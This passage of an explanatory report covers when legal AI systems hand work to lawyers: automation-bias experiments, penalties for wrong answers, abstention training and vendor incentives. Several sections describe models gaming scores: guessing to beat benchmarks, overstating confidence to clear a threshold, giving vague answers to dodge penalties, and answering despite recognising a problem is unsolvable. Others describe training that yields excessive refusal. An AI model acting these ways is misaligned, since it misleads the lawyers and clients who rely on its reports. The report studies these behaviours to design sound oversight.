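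Setting a separate threshold for each group is legally risky and warrants legal advice beforehand. A threshold that depends on a person's race or sex might itself be direct discrimination, which the Act almost never permits.

### Experiments on withholding the prediction

Seeing a score can pull a person's own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a reoffending score at sentencing if the report carried five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score has already anchored them.

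*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared hiding a model's uncertain predictions with showing them. In the study, 198 people looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs about which the model was uncertain. Each person saw some photographs with a notice that the model had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. People were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% with the notice alone. The reported averages imply about 59% with both and 57% with the prediction alone. The notice helped, possibly because people looked harder, but adding the prediction removed most of that gain.

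The result depends on how often the hidden predictions are wrong. Without a notice, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had wrong. On these figures, showing predictions helps overall only if the model is right on more than

8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1) = 63%

of the escalated items. Bondi and colleagues had selected the photographs so that the model was right on half. In Saka's test on human rights cases, the tuned system would have been right on about 85% of the cases it sent to a lawyer, which would favour showing the prediction. The 63% comes from members of the public judging photographs, and Bondi and colleagues themselves doubt that their results will hold for other tasks or for experts. A law office could find its own figure by hiding the prediction on a random half of escalated items for a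 few months and having someone else check the answers.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested withholding predictions in a study of 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and a model predicted each condition separately. After three cases without AI, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either every prediction or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. The table covers only the predictions the system would withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

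| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible predictions may also have seemed more likely because they came to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than their rate without AI, compared with 13 points for the others, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

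A busy lawyer could make the same mistake with a contract. If the system rates 19 clauses and leaves clause 7 blank, she may assume that clause 7 raised no concern. A note saying that nobody has assessed clause 7, with a question for her to answer, would be safer. The experiment doesn't show whether flagging uncertain predictions would have worked better than hiding them, because no clinician saw a flagged one. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, but a law office wouldn't know the right answers in advance.

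### Experiments on showing uncertainty

A system can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: identifying objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments and types of names in sentences. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three likeliest answers, and another saw a list from conformal prediction, which was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. People did better with the variable lists on all three tasks. On emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% with the fixed lists. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on that task, so people using the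 variable lists did worse than the model alone.

A short list might help a lawyer match a clause to one of ten playbook positions. It would help much less with Saka's question of whether there was a violation, because the list for an uncertain case contains both answers. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that such a list doesn't show which answer is more credible, so the reader has to find their own way to choose. For instance, the list doesn't provide the probability that the earlier cost rule needs. They also warn that people misread the average guarantee as applying to the case in front of them. A screen showing "90% guaranteed" beside one client's file would encourage this mistake.

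Giving each group its own conformal limit can make the lists less fair in practice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 people on three tasks, including guessing people's occupations from photographs. With one limit for everyone, the lists raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for those of older people. With a separate limit for each age group, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The changes for older people could be due to chance, but the gap between groups widened on all three tasks. To include the right answer equally often for every group, the system has to give longer lists for people who are harder to classify, and longer lists are less useful. An office that adjusts its thresholds for fairness should therefore also check the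 lawyers' final decisions for each group.

More detailed warnings can also make people rely more on a model. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty information, some saw a single score for the answer, some saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw a highlight on each doubtful word. The word highlights made people agree with the model more often. The diagram made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

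The evidence on word highlights is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which they reduced reliance on wrong answers but often slowed people down. It also cites research in which a model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. For a lawyer, a link to the clause or judgment is probably more useful than a paragraph explaining why the model reached its answer.

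### What to send the lawyer

An office can hide the prediction until the lawyer has recorded her own answer, as in document review. The prediction stays available, as Sargeant and colleagues want, but can't influence her first answer. This takes more time, and she may still switch from a right answer to a wrong one. None of these experiments tested this approach. Anthropic's escalation command puts a recommendation in the same message as the question, so the approver is likely to read it before forming a view.

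The table shows a handover for clause 7 of the supplier's agreement, with invented details. No experiment has tested the parts of this handover together on lawyers.

| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The precise question | Can we accept clause 7, including what we owe if documents go missing? | Practitioners' judgement, with indirect support from Jabbour and colleagues |
| The source passages | The full text of clause 7 and the playbook's position on returning documents | Evidence from outside law, cited in *PaperTrail* |
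| The reason for escalation | Confidence of 91%, below the threshold of 95% | Bondi and colleagues found that a bare notice helped; adding a reason is practitioners' judgement |
| What the system checked and did not check | It compared every clause with the March playbook; nobody uploaded Schedule A | Practitioners' judgement |
| The deadline | The purchasing manager must reply by noon on Thursday | Practitioners' judgement |

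The reason for escalation should also show whether the item needs a lawyer. If a schedule is missing, for example, an assistant could email the supplier for it.

In legal research, confirming that a case exists is not enough to call it "checked". *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), a conceptual paper, recommends checking a source's type, jurisdiction and effective date, how later authorities have treated it, and whether anything has replaced it. If the system confirmed only the citation and the quotation, the handover should list the remaining checks as not done. Otherwise the lawyer may assume someone has already looked for a later decision overruling the case.

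Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the uncertainty score, whether the system flagged or withheld the prediction, and whether the reviewer agreed with the model and why. They think requiring written reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against reviewers approving outputs automatically, but that researchers still need to test which records improve decisions. If the manufacturer's lawyer approves 100 flagged clauses in a row, the threshold may be too high or she may have stopped reading. A colleague who rereads ten of those clauses alongside her reasons has a fair chance of telling which.

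## Scoring models so that abstaining beats guessing

Thresholds, checklists and warnings guard against a model answering when it shouldn't. Developers can also change how often that happens. They train and select models by their scores on tests, and most tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes deducting points for wrong answers, so that a model with low confidence scores better by abstaining. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

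### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test question is about the notice period in an obscure statute, and the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 and abstaining scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when unsure.

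Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The gaps in knowledge arise earlier, when a model is trained to predict text. If 20% of the facts of some kind appear exactly once in the training text, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of such facts after this stage. Minor trial court rulings may well appear only once. Later training can teach a model to abstain when it lacks the facts, but abstaining lowers its score on most leaderboards.

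In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured that loss on 4,326 short factual questions. Four models first answered normally, then with a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers conflicted. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the published scores.

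| Model | Right, normally | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30 points. Most law offices would accept that trade, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank all four models lower with the safeguard.

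### A penalty set by the confidence target

The proposed remedy starts with a confidence target *t*, above which the tester wants an answer. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the answer has probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

An answer's expected score is positive only when the model's confidence, *c*, is greater than the target, *t*, so answering scores better than abstaining only above the target. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, and an answer held with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The penalty is 3 at a target of 0.75 and 1 at a target of 0.5. An ordinary test has a target of 0, which means no penalty for wrong answers.

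The penalty expresses the earlier cost rule in different units. When the manufacturer uses a right answer without review, it saves 150. A wrong answer used without review costs 20,000 minus the 150 saved, or 19,850, about 132 times as much. The manufacturer's threshold of 99.25% gives the same penalty, since 0.9925/0.0075 is also about 132.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in an exam. In the *Nature* experiment, they stated a credit for abstaining that was equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

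### A model that never answers

A model that abstains on every question scores 0, which can be a good result. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested on *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the company Artificial Analysis with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

A score of 0 is fair in one respect for a system that sends every agreement to a lawyer, because the system adds no errors and saves no reading. An office whose system makes too many expensive errors would do better to switch it off. But a score of 0 doesn't show how much useful work the system could have done.

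A tester can expose this by charging for needless escalations. Let *L* be the penalty for a wrong answer and *n* the charge for escalating an item when the system's own draft was right. Escalating now costs *cn* on average, and answering is better when

*c* > *L*/(1 + *L* + *n*).

With *L* = 9 and *n* = 1, the limit falls from 90% to 9/11, or about 82%. To keep it at 90%, the tester has to raise *L* to 18. A system whose drafts are right 80% of the time would average −0.8 per item by escalating everything. The tester needs to collect the draft before the model decides whether to escalate, because otherwise the model could avoid the penalty for escalating by submitting a bad draft.

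It is simpler to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as in the Colorado test. A model that always abstains gets 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones. An office can also weight the two scores by its own mix of files.

### What general tests measure

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some lack a necessary fact. To create the last kind, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They measured how often a model abstained when it should and whether it abstained when it shouldn't.

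In *AbstentionBench*, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. These two models often invented context that the question lacked, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports similar behavior in reasoning models, which did not abstain even when their internal processing reflected that a problem was unsolvable. An escalation trigger that scans the reasoning as well as the answer might catch some of these cases. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use its questions.

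AA-Omniscience provides current scores. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, and models answer from memory without searching. One question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, and the score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right.

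Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 on 1 November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. If each wrong answer lost 9 points and the models gave the same answers, Carbon would score roughly 18 and Fable 5.1 roughly −130. However, Fable 5.1 might answer less often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

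The lowest "hallucination rate" on the page is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A lawyer needs to know the selective risk, which is the share of the answers given that are wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, but its selective risk was about 7%, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1. Both selective risk figures leave out partly correct answers.

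The company also uses the test in its main ranking of models. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. With those weights, one more guess would raise Carbon's index only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to the main leaderboards because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the well-known tests still reward guessing.

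These scores are weak evidence about legal products, which search for sources before they answer. The test questions also have short, exact answers, unlike most questions clients ask.

### How legal tests treat an open question

The 2025 study of legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues counted incomplete answers separately from hallucinated ones. This matters to a buyer because a lawyer who gets an incomplete answer has to do more research, while a hallucinated answer may end up in a brief. The buyer can also use the separate counts to score the tools with whatever penalty suits her office.

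Newer legal tests assess finished work. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work for a lawyer to review. In an example from LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the agent examines eight material contracts and other documents for a $458 million acquisition and drafts a memorandum. It receives no credit unless the memorandum meets all 57 grading criteria.

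Under this standard, an agent with a 99% chance of meeting each criterion independently would complete the task only 56% of the time. The standard also gives the agent a reason to guess. Suppose the agent meets 56 criteria and writes that a lawyer should read the eighth contract because its change-of-control clause is ambiguous. Unless the grading list accepts that note, the agent scores 0, as it would for a wrong reading. A guess would have some chance of full credit, so the implied confidence target is 0. A partner would probably prefer a memorandum that flags the ambiguity to one that guesses.

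Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) presents a version with 120 private tasks, which also reports the share of tasks in which the agent meets every criterion. In a later revision, Artificial Analysis and Harvey check the work against the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination. An agent that could otherwise complete the task can now lose all credit by inventing supporting details. But when an agent is unsure about a required point, guessing still can't lower its score, because leaving the point open already scores 0.

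Escalation can be the right answer in some of Harvey's negotiation tasks. In one described by Blockchain News, the agent reviews proposed changes to a services agreement and must accept, negotiate or escalate each point. Such a task can test whether the agent follows a playbook, but it is a weaker test of how the agent handles uncertainty, because an agent that escalates a clause it cannot interpret gets credit only if the grading list calls for escalation there. A fairer report would give three figures: tasks completed correctly, tasks handed over with the open points correctly marked, and tasks with an unmarked error.

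### Training with a reward for abstention

Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely.

Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If everything except a right answer scores −1, all four responses score the same and training does not favour the abstention. With the three-part reward, the abstention scores 0 and the group average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. If another group has two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. Abstention becomes more likely only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which amounts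 to a confidence target of 50%.

The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of general questions with retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Three-part reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

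Compared with the reward for right answers only, the three-part reward cut wrong answers by 29 points and right answers by about 8. The model left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Since 30% of its answers were still wrong, an office would need to have a lawyer review them or check them another way.

Changing the reward for abstention shifts the balance between answering and abstaining, but perhaps not smoothly. On one of the four sets, Wei and colleagues got abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34% with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Right answers fell from about 58% to 57% and then to 51%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the reward gives direct control over the trade-off. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* repeated the *TruthRL* training with five rewards from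 −1 to 0 and found an abrupt change. At −1, where abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped sharply, and higher rewards made little further difference. A developer who wanted a model to answer 80% of questions might find no reward that produced that rate.

A fixed reward also trains the model toward a single confidence target, but a law firm may want different targets for a court filing and an internal summary. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever target it is given, and reports fine-grained control without a separate decision system. This applies the idea of stating the penalty in the question to training.

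Training can also produce a model that refuses too much. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, gives a higher reward for refusing questions that the model was less likely to answer correctly before this training. The reward starts at 0.1 if the model had a 90% chance of answering correctly and at 0.8 if it had a 20% chance. When the model refuses too often in a batch of questions, the reward for refusing falls towards −1, so the model can't score well by always abstaining.

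More elaborate rewards do not always help much. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstention according to the model's other responses to the same question. It beat a fixed three-part reward on 17 of 31 *AbstentionBench* datasets, while preserving accuracy.

A bare refusal gives the next person little to work with, so *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for abstaining on an unanswerable question and adding a useful clarification. Its researchers warn that models trained only to abstain often add redundant or irrelevant clarifications. They report that a small model improved at both abstaining and clarifying without doing worse on answerable questions. If the result carried over to unemployment claims, the model would decline to decide and name the missing objection to the pay cut.

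None of these results comes from legal work, but researchers have begun to build reward models for it, as in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026). A reward model scores another model's outputs during training. Legal answers are harder to score than trivia answers, because a tester can look up the right answer to a trivia question, whereas two lawyers may disagree about whether clause 7 is acceptable.

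### Gaming the score

The penalty rule uses only whether the model answered and whether it was right, not its stated confidence. An escalation system that compares stated confidence with a threshold is easier to defeat. If the manufacturer releases every output above 95%, a vendor can increase coverage by having its model report 96% confidence on more outputs.

One response is to score the model's stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared gap between that confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 95% raises it to about 0.18, and stating 100% raises it to 0.20, so overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. Used alone, however, the Brier score would give a perfect 0 to a model that gave a certainly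 wrong answer and stated 0% confidence. The tester therefore has to reward right answers as well.

A model can also avoid a penalty by answering vaguely. AA-Omniscience counts an answer that is nearly right but lacks detail as partly correct, which neither adds nor subtracts a point. For example, a model could answer "a few weeks" when asked for a notice period. In legal work that answer could be worse than an abstention, because a client might act on it. A grader for legal questions should require the precision the task needs and treat a misleadingly vague answer as wrong.

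Developers might also train on published questions. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compares scores on its public and private questions. The average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points.

Kalai and colleagues suggest testing the same model at several stated targets and comparing its accuracy and error rates. A model can't do better on this test just by reporting higher numbers, because as the target rises it has to answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right.

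### Choosing a penalty for legal work

The more serious objection is that no single penalty suits every legal task. Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious an error is depends on context, and contrast a made-up acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Errors in an internal summary and in an eviction deadline differ at least as much. Their scoring has only three categories (right, wrong and abstained), so a misread indemnity and a misspelled company name in the same contract count as equally wrong.

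Stating the penalty in the prompt solves part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely do this, but a legal department or its vendor usually writes the system's instructions and could set a different target for each type of work. It would then have to check that the model follows those targets, because the four models in the *Nature* experiment were already overconfident at a target of 75%.

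The penalty for wrong answers can change which system a buyer chooses. Suppose the manufacturer tests two systems on 200 agreements. System A answers 180, gets two of them wrong and escalates the other 20. System B answers 120, all correctly, and escalates the other 80.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 − 2 = 176 | 120 |
| 132 | 178 − 264 = −86 | 120 |

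At the manufacturer's costs, System B is clearly better on this test. But a high penalty makes the score very sensitive to luck. If one of System B's 120 answers had been wrong, its score would have been 119 − 132 = −13. Even with no errors, 120 answers are far too few to establish that its error rate is within the manufacturer's limit of 0.75%.

A vendor that publishes only a combined score has chosen the penalty for wrong answers on its customers' behalf. If it instead publishes the numbers of right, wrong and escalated items for each type of work, the manufacturer can apply a penalty of 132 to errors in supplier agreements and a much lower one to errors in internal summaries.

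## Product measures and prices that reward or punish escalation

A model can abstain well in tests and still send too little to lawyers in a product, because the people who configure, sell and use the product have their own targets. A legal department may lower the confidence threshold for answering to raise the share of requests it resolves without a lawyer, and a law firm that charges a fixed fee earns less profit for every minute its lawyers spend reviewing outputs.

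### Two products and 1,000 requests

Suppose the manufacturer's legal department tries two products on 1,000 routine requests from staff. Both use the same model, whose drafts are wrong in 60 cases, and the lawyers catch every error that reaches them. A review costs 100. An uncaught error costs 5,000 on average, less than in the supplier agreements because many of these requests are minor. All the figures are invented.

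| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 50 | 300 |
| Resolved without a lawyer | 95% | 70% |
| Errors lawyers catch | 3 | 53 |
| Escaped errors | 57 | 7 |
| Cost of reviews | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost of escaped errors | 285,000 | 35,000 |
| Total cost | 290,000 | 65,000 |

Product B's 250 extra reviews cost 25,000 and catch 50 more errors, which is 500 per additional error caught. Product A is cheaper if the average error costs less than 500, which may be true of questions about where to find a form. But Product A chooses its escalations badly, since 50 requests picked at random would contain three errors on average. A manager who looks only at the share of requests resolved without a lawyer would still see Product A ahead by 25 percentage points.

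### Targets that count escalation as failure

Checkbox, which sells software for sorting requests to company legal departments, recommends this measure. Its *Self-Service vs. Lawyer-Assisted* (2026) calls the share of self-service requests completed without a lawyer the most important indicator, and suggests a target of at least 80% for confidentiality agreements and standard vendor contracts. Product A would meet that target, but Product B would not. Checkbox also recommends that escalation rates "stay low and consistent".

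It makes sense for Checkbox to watch escalations, because if one type of request keeps reaching lawyers, a template may be out of date and the department should fix it. But lowering the threshold also reduces escalations, and none of the five measures Checkbox recommends counts wrong answers.

Vendors advertise their results in the same terms. Checkbox's *The Legal Industry Is Chasing a 10–20% Gain* claims that the company's AI agents at Hitachi resolved more than 2,700 conversations without a lawyer, and that 90% of 1,000 conflict-of-interest disclosures were approved automatically. These figures don't show how many of the 900 approved disclosures a lawyer would have refused.

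Response-time goals can also penalise escalation. If the software answers in two minutes and a lawyer takes eight hours, the average response time is about 26 minutes for Product A and 2 hours 25 minutes for Product B. Checkbox recommends separate figures for self-service and lawyer responses, which removes most of this penalty.

User ratings probably favour definite answers. Checkbox suggests a short survey when a request closes, and treats it as a strong signal to move more work to self-service if users rate self-service as highly as the lawyers. But a purchasing manager who gets a wrong "yes" in two minutes has no reason to complain that day. Checkbox's *The Grey Area Between What AI Can Do in Legal* describes a hypothetical business team that signs a contract drafted by AI. The legal department learns of a bad liability clause only when a dispute begins three months later, after the survey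 would have recorded a satisfied user.

Ryan Daniels runs the AI-based law firm Crosby. In Sequoia Capital's *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, an interview by one of his investors, he says that even a sophisticated chief executive often can't judge the quality of legal work without an expert. Ratings can show that users feel dismissed, but a lawyer has to check whether the answers were right.

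The customer can resist some of this pressure. Checkbox's *Legal Self-Service* treats "deflecting" repetitive requests as the goal but lets the legal team set the escalation thresholds and triggers. That protection is weak if the person who sets the thresholds also has to meet the 80% target.

### Prices that make each review a cost

Customer-service software vendors have gone further and built the target into the price. *Software's Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents* (Jia, 2025) reports that in August 2024 Zendesk announced that customers would pay only for issues its AI agent resolved from start to finish, so an escalation to a human is free. This protects customers from paying for automation that didn't work, but it gives the vendor a reason to avoid escalating. At an invented price of 2 per resolved request, the vendor would earn 1,900 from Product A and 1,400 from Product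 B. Supplying Product B would therefore earn the vendor 500 less, even though it saves the customer 225,000.

Pricing by outcome is riskier in law than in customer service, because a customer with a broken order will usually complain quickly, while a bad indemnity clause may go unnoticed for years. Stripe's *Pricing models for legal AI companies* describes this pricing as relatively uncommon in legal AI, largely because it is hard to prove that the software caused a result such as lower spending on outside lawyers.

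In Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, Crosby co-founder Daniels explains that his law firm, which negotiates commercial contracts, charges a fixed fee per deal, however many drafts the two sides exchange. He and his co-founder rejected hourly billing so that everyone at the firm would have a strong incentive to spend less human time on each task. Sacra, a market research company, estimates the fee at about $400 per contract review. If a lawyer's hour costs the firm $200 (an invented figure), a half-hour review leaves $300 of the fee, and an extra hour spent on an odd definition reduces that to $100. Under hourly billing, the firm could charge for that extra hour. Artificial Lawyer's *The Crosby Story* reports Daniels's admission that Crosby sometimes loses money on a piece of work.

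Daniels argues that a single fee per deal aligns the firm with its clients, who want to sign quickly, whereas a charge for each draft would reward stubborn negotiation. He is right about needless rounds of negotiation, but clients also want protection from terms that may hurt them later, and a firm paid once per deal saves time by accepting such terms. Hourly billing has the opposite fault, because it makes needless escalation profitable.

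Crosby's liability for its work, by contrast, encourages escalation. The firm carries malpractice insurance, and Daniels says it could not exist as a business without standing behind its reviews. How far this offsets the fee's effect depends on how often errors lead to claims. Suppose an error costs the client $5,000, but only one error in 20 leads to a claim for that amount. The firm's expected loss per error is then $250. Spending an extra $200 on a review that would find any error is worthwhile for the firm only if the chance of an error is above 80%, compared with 4% for the client. Damage to the firm's reputation would narrow this gap, but only if clients find out about the errors.

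### Lawyers judged by the minute

Crosby reports its human review time to the whole company every week, and Daniels says that engineers, lawyers and operations staff all work to reduce it. Bain Capital Ventures' *Crosby Is Building the Agentic Law Firm of the Future* says the long-term goal is to bring a lawyer's minutes per page as close to zero as possible. Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster* reports that a review often takes 30 minutes, and that Daniels hopes to reduce it to three to five minutes of deeper thought.

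Review time can fall because the drafts have improved or because the lawyers have stopped reading carefully. Daniels takes falling review times as a sign that lawyers are relying more on the AI. If the drafts were no better, that reliance would be automation bias. A firm needs an independent check of finished contracts to know which has happened.

Crosby's engineers, researchers and lawyers also meet three times a week to discuss what went wrong in any review that took more than about two hours. The meetings are a good way to find faults in the software. But some contracts need two hours, and a lawyer who expects to explain every long review may cut one short. Discussing a few randomly chosen short reviews too would show whether anyone had missed something.

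Daniels concedes that Crosby focused too much on efficiency. Its lawyers felt that they were working for the AI system and were constantly being pushed to go faster. The firm had been sending them contracts unless they marked themselves unavailable, so it now lets them ask for the next contract when they are ready. According to Daniels, human lawyers have contributed to every one of the firm's nearly 30,000 deals, so the risk is hurried review rather than no review.

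### READY: testing the model and its reviewers together

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, designed their READY framework not to reward a low escalation rate by itself. An office first sets a reliability target for the model and its reviewers together. It then looks for the cheapest escalation policy that meets the target and tests that policy on new cases.

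In the clinical experiment, the researchers split the 750 cases in half. On one half, they chose for each AI system the confidence threshold that needed the least review while beating the target by five percentage points. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other half. A system passed only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its combined reliability also met the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies passed with the five-point margin and 46% passed without it.

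At the 76% target, GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to reviewers, the lowest share of the 16 systems, and was the only system to fail the target. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%, below the target. It would have come first in a ranking by cases resolved without a human. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a reviewer, because it stated only five different confidence values and no usable threshold was strict enough.

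The share of cases needing review depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right, but no clinician reviewed the cases. When they lowered the assumption to 80%, the average share needing review rose from 53% to 76%, and in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, every case went to a reviewer. The average share also rose, from 53% to 70%, when a successful answer had to be free of serious faults in how the system reached it. A legal office must likewise decide whether a memorandum that reaches the right conclusion but cites the wrong case counts as a success.

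Sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a reviewer and applying the confidence threshold to the rest did slightly better than the researchers expected. This simple written rule required review of 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the threshold alone. Indeterminate verdicts were wrong more often in this set of cases, so an office would need to check whether a similar rule suits its own work.

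READY's standard measure of cost also affects the choice between Products A and B, because it covers running the model and paying the reviewers but not the harm from errors. With perfect reviewers, Product A's reliability is 94.3% and Product B's is 99.3%. At a target of 92%, both would pass and the method would select Product A because it needs less review, although it costs the manufacturer 225,000 more. At a target of 98%, only Product B would pass. The framework allows a separate limit on losses, which would help, but the experiment did not use one. The experiment also treated every review as equally expensive and did not measure how long reviewers took or how many cases they could handle.

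### When escalations exceed the lawyers' hours

Suppose the 1,000 requests arrive every month and a proper review takes half an hour. Product B's 300 escalations take 150 hours of a lawyer's time. If the manufacturer's lawyer has 100 hours a month, she can review 200 requests, and the backlog grows by 100 each month. After three months, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about six weeks.

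She could instead spend 20 minutes on each and finish on time. If rushing made her miss three in ten of the 53 errors, the additional missed errors, about 16, would cost 80,000, whereas another 50 hours of a lawyer's time would cost 10,000.

A fixed threshold takes no account of how many hours are available. If the number of requests doubles, so does the number of escalations. The department can use its hours better by ranking the escalated requests, but ranking by confidence alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the lawyer has 70 minutes left on a Friday and three requests waiting:

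| Request | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Review time | Expected loss per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
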